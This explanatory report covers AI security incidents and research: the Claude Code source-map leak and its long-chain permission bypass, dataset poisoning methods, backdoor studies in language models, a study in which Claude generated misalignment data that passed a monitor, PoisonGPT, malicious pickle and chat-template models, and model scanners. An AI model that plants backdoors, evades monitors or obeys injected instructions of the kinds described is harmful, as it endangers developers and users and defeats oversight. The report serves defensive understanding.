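Claude Code runs on the user's computer and connects to Anthropic's models. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, as minified code, in which a program has shortened the names and removed the comments. Computers can run this code, but people can barely read it. For debugging, developers also produce a source map, a file that links the minified code to the original. Anthropic published version 2.1.88 with its source map included. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explains that the map pointed to a publicly downloadable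 archive of the original code on Anthropic's cloud storage. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, posted the discovery on X, and within hours people had copied about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code to other sites.

Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked. The leak exposed the "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions, lets it use tools and limits what it may do. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the weights of Anthropic's models weren't exposed.

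People disagreed about how much of this was new. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the minified program was already public and contained the model's instructions as readable text. Others had already reverse-engineered the tool. But the leak added the original names, comments and structure of the code, which make it far quicker to understand. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the leak also showed competitors dozens of features Anthropic had built but not yet launched. One was an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle.

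Several consequences followed within days.

Anthropic sent a copyright notice to GitHub, which hosted most copies of the leaked code. GitHub removed about 8,100 repositories, most of them unrelated to the leak. The notice had named a repository that GitHub linked to Anthropic's own public one, so the takedown spread to copies of the public version. Anthropic then limited the takedown to the named repository and 96 copies, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns*.

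The developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding tool to produce Claw-Code, a version of Claude Code's core design in another programming language. Its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's files. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* adds that Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and that US courts have refused copyright for works made entirely by AI. So Anthropic's legal claim may be weaker than it would be for human-written code, and in practice the company can't get the design back.

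Criminals offered fake "leaked Claude Code" downloads that installed password-stealing software. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* found these within 24 hours of the leak. The same group had probably been running the scheme since February under the names of more than 25 other products, so it needed only the leak's publicity and did not use the code.

The security company Adversa AI reported a serious weakness in Claude Code's permission system, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026). Users can write rules that forbid certain commands, such as those that send data over the internet. To keep the program fast, Anthropic had limited its checks to 50 commands in a chain. If a chain was longer, the program skipped the rules and just asked the user for permission, without indicating that it had skipped them. An attacker could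 therefore leave instructions in a shared project that led Claude to run a long series of ordinary-looking commands with a forbidden one among them. In Adversa's tests, the model itself refused some of the more obvious attacks.

Adversa quoted a code comment that explained the limit of 50. Minified code normally has no comments, so the researchers almost certainly worked from the leaked source. Anthropic appears to have fixed the flaw by version 2.1.90.

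Simple measures would have prevented the leak. Claude Code's build tool creates source maps by default, so a developer has to switch them off or exclude them. InfoQ suggests listing the files allowed in each release, or doing a trial run that shows the package's contents before it goes out. The list is safer because it also blocks files that nobody thought of, and a machine can enforce it. Even a crude size limit might have caught the stray file, which was 59.8 megabytes. Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had bypassed its normal safeguards, which suggests that they didn't include such a check, even though a similar leak had happened in February 2025. A leak can do much more damage if it includes a working credential, like the key exposed in the 2026 hijacking of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models.

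### Is secrecy a defence?

Many security specialists distrust the idea of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Their argument goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. He held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machine or the manual, as long as the key is secret. An army can change a key in minutes but needs years to replace every machine. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find its flaws. Cryptographers took this argument seriously, and the US government chose its current encryption standard, AES, through an open competition in which rival teams attacked each other's designs.

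The opposing view is that machine learning has no equivalent of AES. Researchers can prove that certain image classifiers ignore very small changes to a picture, but no such proof covers jailbreaks or the many other ways to mislead a model. If every model can be fooled with enough effort, a measure that makes this harder has some value.

Claude Code's permission system supports Kerckhoffs's principle that security shouldn't depend on keeping a design secret. The system is ordinary software with a clear correct behavior, since a forbidden command should stay forbidden however long the chain of commands is. Nobody reported the flaw while the readable code was private, and outsiders found it within days of the leak. The disclosure left users better off, at least once they had updated. But they were lucky that the outsiders reported the flaw, because a criminal who read the same comment would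 have kept quiet.

The leak also exposed a defence that depends on secrecy. According to Trend Micro, Claude Code could add descriptions of fake tools to its traffic to spoil the data of anyone training a model on it. A competitor who knows this can look for the fakes and delete them. Kerckhoffs would have advised against relying on such a defence, and Anthropic would be wise to assume it no longer works against a careful opponent.

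His principle is harder to apply to the model itself, because it's unclear what the key would be. The weights are the obvious candidate, but a developer can't replace them in minutes, and they influence every answer the model gives. An attacker can use those answers to train a copy of the model, whereas a good cipher reveals nothing useful about its key however many messages an enemy collects. Publishing a model's weaknesses also doesn't lead to the same kind of repair. Anthropic could correct its permission rules in the next release, but a developer who learns of a new jailbreak can usually only train the model to resist that one and some similar ones.

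So the case for secrecy is stronger here, but it still depends on how much work a secret adds and how often attackers have to repeat that work. Hiding an image classifier's scores means perhaps ten to a hundred times as much work for each picture, and every new attacker has to do it again. GPT-2's weights cost $50,000 to reproduce, but only one team had to pay, because the students then posted their model for anyone to download free. The name of a parent model is a still weaker secret, since a test takes a few minutes and the first person to run it can publish the result.

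Reviewers can ask whether a protection would be lost if one person worked out a detail and posted it online, which is more useful than asking whether the detail is sensitive. If it would be lost, the developer should plan for the detail to become public and treat any delay as a bonus. OpenAI more or less did this with GPT-2, using the months before others replicated the model to study misuse and detection.

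Secrecy also hinders defenders. Gokaslan and Cohen wanted a public model partly for research on detection, and OpenAI gave the same reason for its final release. OpenAI also published a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, though it admitted that people could use the detector to learn how to evade it. A company can get some outside scrutiny without publishing anything by hiring testers and showing them the code under a confidentiality agreement. This is the sensible minimum for software like Claude Code's permission system. But far fewer people read the code than after a public release, and they see only what the company chooses to show them.

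## Poisoned training data from web pages that changed owner

An attacker can also change what a model learns without knowing anything secret about it. The makers of large image datasets publish the web address of every picture, and some of those addresses are on domains that anyone can buy. In 2023 researchers estimated how much of each dataset an attacker could take over this way, and at what cost. Later experiments measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor, which is surprisingly little for language models.

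### Buying part of an image dataset

Many image models learn from pictures paired with captions. The public dataset LAION-5B has five billion such pairs, and its pictures take up several hundred terabytes. Storing and distributing that much data is expensive, and copyright or privacy rules may forbid it. The maintainers therefore publish only an index of each picture's web address and caption. Developers run a program that downloads whatever is at each address.

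The picture at an address may have changed since the maintainers visited. A domain name's holder has to keep paying to renew it, and if they stop, someone else can register it and decide what every address on the domain returns. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the later downloader see different content at the same address.

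They examined ten datasets and later added three newer ones. The table gives their results for six. The last two columns are minimum figures.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
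| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by spending only $60 a year on expired domains. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

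The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands, so the researchers checked whether anyone still did. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains, and if at least half of its requests to them were for that dataset. They still counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. (Their own server returned only a "not found" message.)

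The captions are fixed in the index, so someone who buys a domain can change only the pictures. An attacker has to find captions that already suit the purpose and replace the pictures that go with them. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using only domains that cost $1,000 or less in total. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. In one test, the attack made the model put a particular picture in the wrong category 60% of the time. In another, it made a safety filter treat a particular picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

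The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. They searched CC-3M for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in a similar search of LAION-400M, but they could have missed an attacker whose pictures looked much like the originals, because they didn't have the original files for an exact comparison.

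### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

In the same paper's second attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, an attacker who knows when Wikipedia will copy an article for a snapshot edits it just beforehand. The attacker doesn't have to buy anything. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so developers train on the full snapshots it publishes. It copies the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but they can't remove it from a snapshot that already contains it.

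The English edition is so large that a snapshot takes nearly a day. The software works through the articles in order of their ID numbers, and its pace hardly changes from one snapshot to the next, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is the time the new snapshot starts, which Wikipedia publishes, t₀′ is the time the previous snapshot started, and t′ is the time the previous snapshot reached the article. If the previous snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at 05:20, a new one starting at 08:00 should reach it at about 13:20.

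Most of these estimates were within 30 minutes of the time the researchers later reconstructed from the edit history. That reconstruction was itself uncertain by about half an hour, so they assumed an attacker could get within an hour. About 32% of the reversals they studied took longer than that. They calculated that if an attacker made one well-timed edit to every article, at least 6.5% of the edits would appear in the snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%, mainly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots.

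The researchers made no edits, and they accept that Wikipedia would block anyone who tried to edit articles on this scale. The figure is more useful read as the chance that any one edit succeeds, about one in 15. An attacker who targets a single article can also try again at the next snapshot.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data the attacker controls. On that view, larger language models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to poison more of it.

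Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

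The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it the openings of 300 documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity, or unlikelihood, of the text it wrote. A perplexity increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

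The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share of the training text at every size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor, and the model behaved normally without the trigger. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's API gave similar results. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also found that a small,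 constant number of poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content.

This result does not show that 250 web pages can take over any model. The leading models are much larger than 13 billion weights. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. A backdoor that makes an AI agent steal a password in one situation might need more examples. The researchers also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

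The number of poisoned examples doesn't always determine how well an attack works, either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that worked equally well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. But poison made up 40% of the data in both cases, far more than an outsider could usually supply.

Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but it's harder to get a developer to collect them and to get them past its filters, which can easily remove pages of random tokens. Poisoning Wikipedia would be difficult because, at a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 well-timed edits to get 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot, and the volunteer editors would surely notice. It may be more realistic to go through a developer's suppliers, since contractors often provide fine-tuning data.

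### When clean data strengthens the poison

If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, adding clean data won't weaken their effect much. In some cases it strengthens the effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned data that had almost no effect until they mixed it with clean data of the same kind.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German. They then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and kept only answers that consisted of numbers. Another copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and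 everyone else's in English, even though no training example contained a German word.

This works because of a contrast between the two sets. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. The training method tends to link German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any trace of German, which leaves only the name. Clarke and colleagues described this with a simple statistical model, in which L is the fraction of the trait that the fine-tuned model shows when the trigger appears:

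L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1) raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the close match with the experiment isn't a test of it.

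The effect also appeared in quite different settings.

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured | Poison alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 requests from Michael, answered with outdated bird names | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task's grading, with a prompt asking for this | Gives harmful or hostile answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
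| 500 handwritten digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

An attacker might not have to supply the clean data. A developer who collects examples of one task from many sources will probably have plenty already, so the attacker only needs to mark the poisoned examples with something the others lack. The number-list version works only if the model that wrote the lists and the model being trained start from the same weights, so the attacker would have to know which model the developer starts from. The bird-name version doesn't have this limitation. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two small language models, and nobody has yet shown the effect in large models or in training from scratch.

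### What a hash catches and what it misses

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued guidance called *AI Data Security* (2025). Its advice on web datasets largely follows Carlini and colleagues. It recommends that the maintainers of an index record a hash of each picture when they collect it, and that anyone who downloads the dataset discard any picture whose hash doesn't match.

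Suppose a dataset's index lists a picture of a stop sign with the caption "red stop sign". The maintainers visited the page in March and recorded the picture's hash. A developer downloads the dataset in September.

| What happened | Does the hash match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The domain expired in June, and its buyer put up a different picture | No | The developer discards the poisoned picture |
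| In July the site's owner made the same picture smaller | No | The developer discards a harmless picture |
| An attacker bought the domain in February and put up a poisoned picture | Yes | The developer trains on the poisoned picture |
| The picture is genuine, but a contractor gave it the caption "speed limit sign" | Yes | The developer trains on the wrong caption |

In the last two rows, the problem arose before the maintainers recorded anything, so the hash can't reveal it. A hash of a whole Wikipedia snapshot has the same limitation, because the snapshot would already include the attacker's edit. Maintainers who add hashes to an old index by downloading the pictures again may also record an attacker's picture as the correct one.

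Checking hashes discards many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared the CC-3M pictures from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. A developer who checked every hash would lose about two-thirds of the dataset, almost entirely because of dead links and routine changes such as resizing. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes.

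Hashes also help only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, the researchers found only one that could verify them. After the researchers contacted maintainers, six of the larger datasets added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, which accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads they saw. The three datasets they added to their study in 2023 still had no hashes.

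### Trusted sources, quarantine and testing

Data can be bad from the start even when it comes from a reliable supplier. The maintainers in Carlini and colleagues' study were honest, but they had published a list of pages that other people controlled. The NSA and its partners suggest that customers ask for a formal certificate that a dataset or model contains no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens the certificate a good deal, because a supplier that has never looked for poison can sign it truthfully.

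Data from a general crawl of the web may have no maintainer to ask and no original version to compare it with. The agencies recommend looking for agreement between websites, for instance by accepting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many sites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one, but the check would also remove pictures that appear only once. The agencies also say that an organisation that can't check crawled data properly should avoid using it, which is reasonable advice for a hospital building a small classifier but hardly possible for a company training a large language model.

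Quarantine means holding new data back until someone has checked it. It works well against timed edits because these must enter the snapshot before moderators revert them. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot temporarily and apply trusted moderators' corrections before publishing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikipedia could also copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Moderators take about 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so an attacker editing at a random time would miss the snapshot roughly 90% of the time. Neither measure helps much with articles that few people watch or edits that look correct to a human reader.

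Testing is less reliable. The agencies advise running software that looks for unusual examples before every round of training, but an attacker can write examples that don't look unusual. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would pursue aims its developers didn't intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Claude could practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker normally couldn't do, so developers have a good reason to keep their screening tools private. Anthropic also has other defences besides these monitors.

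Clarke and colleagues' results create a different problem for quarantine. A developer might fine-tune a small model on a new batch alone, see nothing wrong, and add the batch to the main dataset, where the clean data would activate the backdoor. Testing the mixture the developer plans to use would be safer, but the tester would still have to guess the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest another measure, which they haven't tested: removing anything that identifies the source of an example, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data from different suppliers. If the poisoned examples have no feature that the clean ones lack, nothing can act as a trigger. In the number-list experiment, removing the names eliminated the effect.

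Two other parts of the agencies' guidance look weaker in light of these experiments. One is the advice to add more clean data so that it outnumbers the poison. The agencies recommend this only when there are few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference in those cases. It does help against some attacks, but a developer shouldn't count on it. The other is the rule of thumb that slow changes in performance suggest data drift (a gradual change in what users send a model), while sudden ones suggest an attack. A backdoored model performs normally until someone uses the trigger, so monitoring its average performance would show neither kind of change.

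Their advice on keeping data safe after collection is sounder. The developer signs each dataset when it arrives, and anyone who later changes it signs the new version. The database keeps every earlier version, and if the database's certificate fails a check at the start of a training run, the developer stops the run and investigates. These steps don't detect poison already in the data when it arrives, but they make it much harder for an intruder or an employee to add some later without leaving a trace.

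### Limiting what one labeller can do

People who label or write training examples can poison them without altering a web page. *Poison the well* (2023), an Australian policy paper from Cyber Security CRC, treated human labelling as a separate threat from attacks on datasets.

The protection gained by splitting the work among many labellers depends on whether an attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. Suppose 50 people label 2,000 examples each, for a total of 100,000. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on preference data, which labellers produce by choosing the better of two answers. In that work, an attacker had to poison about 5% of the dataset to plant a backdoor that worked on any request. Each of the 50 labellers handles 2%, so three would have to conspire. But Qwen3-8B learned to answer Michael in German from about 500 poisoned examples, a quarter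 of what a single labeller handles. To keep everyone below 250 examples, the developer would need more than 400 labellers, and vetting that many people would be difficult.

Having two people label each example is a stronger safeguard. If the developer pairs labellers at random and keeps only the labels on which they agree, one dishonest labeller can't get a false label accepted unless an honest one makes the same mistake. If two of the 50 labellers conspire, they make up only one of the 1,225 possible pairs, so they would control about 82 of the 100,000 examples. Five conspirators would control about 816, which could be enough for an attack. Because this method doubles the labelling work, a developer might reserve it for the data that teaches a model what to refuse.

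A second labeller, however, would find nothing wrong with a list of numbers written by a German-speaking model. Recording who supplied each example helps more against that kind of poison, because the developer can then remove everything from that source and retrain if the finished model misbehaves.

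## Harmful files on a public model hub

Many developers download a finished model without seeing the data used to train it. The largest source is Hugging Face, which hosted about 3.27 million public model repositories (folders of files with a history of changes) in November 2026. A malicious model can harm its users by giving wrong answers because someone altered its weights, or by running code on the computer that opens its file. Measures that stop one of these attacks often don't stop the other.

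### PoisonGPT and its one false fact

In 2023 the security company Mithril Security demonstrated the danger of altered weights. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The edited model answered other questions normally. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the publisher name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

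Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name, so the trick relied on people misreading or mistyping it. According to the AI Incident Database, the fake page warned visitors that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it didn't mention the edit. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what it had done.

The researchers used a published method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in the middle of the model. Let W be that matrix, k the input it receives when the model reads "the first man who landed on the moon", and v the output that would lead the model to answer "Yuri Gagarin". In its simplest form, the edit is

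W′ = W + (v − W k) kᵀ / (kᵀ k)

If the input is k, the last term adds v − W k, so the output becomes v. For any other input x, the size of the change depends on kᵀ x, which measures how much x has in common with k. Most questions have little in common with the moon landing, so their answers hardly change. ROME's full formula also accounts for the inputs the matrix usually receives, which limits the side effects further.

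### Why benchmarks miss the edit

Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises hateful statements. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%. ToxiGen is a weak test for this edit because it has nothing to do with space history, but a general-knowledge test wouldn't do much better. If one of its 10,000 questions were about the moon landing, the edit would lower the model's score by 0.01 percentage points. For a model that normally gets 60% right, choosing a different 10,000 questions of the same kind would typically move the score by about half a point.

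To find the edit by questioning the model, a tester has to ask about the altered fact, which only the attacker knows. Backdoors from poisoned training data are hard to find for the same reason. A tester who has the original model can compare the hashes of the two files instead of the models' answers. This takes seconds and shows that someone changed the weights.

### How opening a file can run code

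A program saves a model by turning the objects in its memory into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialisation. Loading the file reverses this. Python, the language of most machine learning software, has a built-in format for this called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the loader carries them out in order. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of these instructions can import a function by name, call it, or alter an existing object. A complicated model may need all of them, but they are a risk because the file's author chooses which function is called.

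| Instruction | In an ordinary model | In a malicious one |
|---|---|---|
| Import a function | The library function that rebuilds an array of weights | The function that passes commands to the operating system |
| Supply its arguments | The array's size and number format | The attacker's command |
| Call it | The array appears in memory | The command runs |

The command runs while the file loads, before anyone has asked the model a question, and it has the same access to the computer as the user's own program.

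Some model formats store only weights, with no instructions for importing or calling code. A safetensors file, for example, begins with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each array, and the rest is numbers that the loader copies into memory. An attacker could run code through such a file only by exploiting a flaw in the loader.

Pickle is still common because it is convenient and can store almost any Python object. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 9.3% of these repositories, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. One file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

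A restricted loader is a compromise that reads pickle files but calls only functions on an approved list. PickleBall, a tool that builds such lists automatically, blocked all 84 malicious models in its developers' test collection, but it also blocked 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

A safe file format does not protect against PoisonGPT. The edited weights are ordinary numbers, so Mithril could have distributed them as safetensors and the model would have given the same answers.

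### Code and settings that come with the weights

A repository usually contains more than weights. It may include Python scripts, installation instructions and a configuration file, any of which an attacker can use even if the weights are in a safe format.

In May 2026 someone uploaded to Hugging Face an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. The uploader copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and told users to run an accompanying script that fetched password-stealing software for Windows, according to The Hacker News (2026). CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had counted 244,000 downloads before the repository was taken down. The number of infected computers is probably much lower, because one person can download a repository many times and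 the malware ran only on Windows.

A configuration file can also make the loading software run Python code from the repository, but only if the user has switched on a setting that trusts remote code. Some genuine models require this setting. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that used this method on 24 November. The security company JFrog found that an AI agent had built it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account published another model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

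Language models also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. In GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, the template is inside the model file, while Safetensors models usually have it in a separate file. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all the public model repositories on 26 November, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. Many programs run templates in a restricted environment that can't reach the operating system. The attackers didn't need that access, because a template can add text to the model's input that the user never sees.

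Three of the models came from one account. When the user typed a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This could work on an agent with permission to run commands, but an ordinary chatbot would have no way to obey.

An account called Mir2k uploaded the other two on 22 and 24 November (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). Each had a program for controlling a Windows computer remotely, stored after the weights, where loaders never read. The program did nothing by itself, but on 26 November Mir2k changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the program from the model file and start it. The safetensors loader refuses any file with bytes left over, so it would have rejected the hidden program, but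 it doesn't check templates.

The scan found five harmful repositories among 3.27 million, but it looked only for particular kinds of tampering in GGUF files, so its count isn't a total for the hub. Some campaigns don't involve a model file. In December, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported that 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are web apps the hub runs for its users, advertised fake game cheats.

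### How well scanners work

Hugging Face chose to scan pickle files for harmful ones rather than ban them all or ignore the danger. One of its tools, PickleScan, reads a file's instructions without running them and looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that PickleScan had missed. Each began with code that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets a remote attacker type commands on the victim's machine. The files used 7z compression instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which probably explains why the scanner passed them. Both files were also broken at a point just after the malicious code.

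A break in a pickle file can also keep PickleScan from detecting dangerous code. ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to the disk, and PickleScan flagged it correctly. When the researchers inserted one faulty instruction just before the end, PickleScan reported an error but no dangerous function, because it checked that the whole file was valid before scanning it. Python's loader carries out instructions without checking the whole file first, so it wrote the text before it reached the faulty instruction. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to handle broken files.

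Attackers can also replace a listed function with another that has the same effect. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested 15 files that ran commands through various functions. PickleScan caught 11 and ModelScan, a similar tool, caught 7. Adding more functions to the list causes false alarms, because harmless models use many of the same ones.

Two studies published in late 2026 measured how often scanners miss malicious models and flag harmless ones. Qin and colleagues built a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models to compare their scanner, DITTO, with three others. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and checked whether other scanners would have caught each one.

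| Scanner | Benchmark files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Share of the 41 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 29% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 56% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 80% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 93% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | Not tested |

PickleScan's perfect score on the benchmark is misleading because the error rates cover only files that a scanner could read. PickleScan and the other two older tools could not read seven malicious files with unusual packaging. The 41 models from the hubs are better evidence of how PickleScan does in practice, and it missed nearly half of them. Fickling caught more, but it is of little use because it also flags almost every harmless file.

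The results also depend on how researchers count detections. Most of the malicious files in Qin and colleagues' benchmark came from the PickleBall collection, and Fickling missed hardly any of them. When Ali and Case ran Fickling on the same collection, it detected only 2 of 84. The teams probably treated Fickling's crashes and warnings differently.

DITTO records what each suspicious function would do and asks a language model whether that looks like normal loading. Its accuracy depends on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although these were demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker might also hide instructions to the language model in a file. Qin and colleagues tried one such trick and it failed, but they acknowledge that better ones might work.

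Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs each model in an isolated process and monitors its system calls, such as those for reading a password file and then opening a network connection. Disguising a function doesn't hide these calls, and the tool detected all 29 published evasion tricks that Ali and Case tried. On the PickleBall collection, it raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Most of the missed files did nothing harmful when they ran, and several needed Windows or software that wasn't installed. A payload triggered only by a particular date or input could also escape detection. The survey counted only the 41 models that ModelShield detected, so it doesn't show how many the tool missed.

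As with distillation detectors, most alarms will be false because real attacks are rare. Ali and Case found about one attack for every 2,600 Hugging Face models they scanned. At that rate, even DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean about 18 false alarms for every real attack, and PickleScan's 28.7% would mean more than 700. Among the popular files that Qin and colleagues surveyed, Hugging Face had labelled 21 "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless. Users who see such warnings will soon learn to ignore them.

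Using several scanners reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. Hugging Face shows the most severe label that any of its scanners gives, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). In that study's tests, one scanner caught a malicious model in the Keras format that the others missed, but two scanners raised warnings about harmless Keras models just because they contained custom code.

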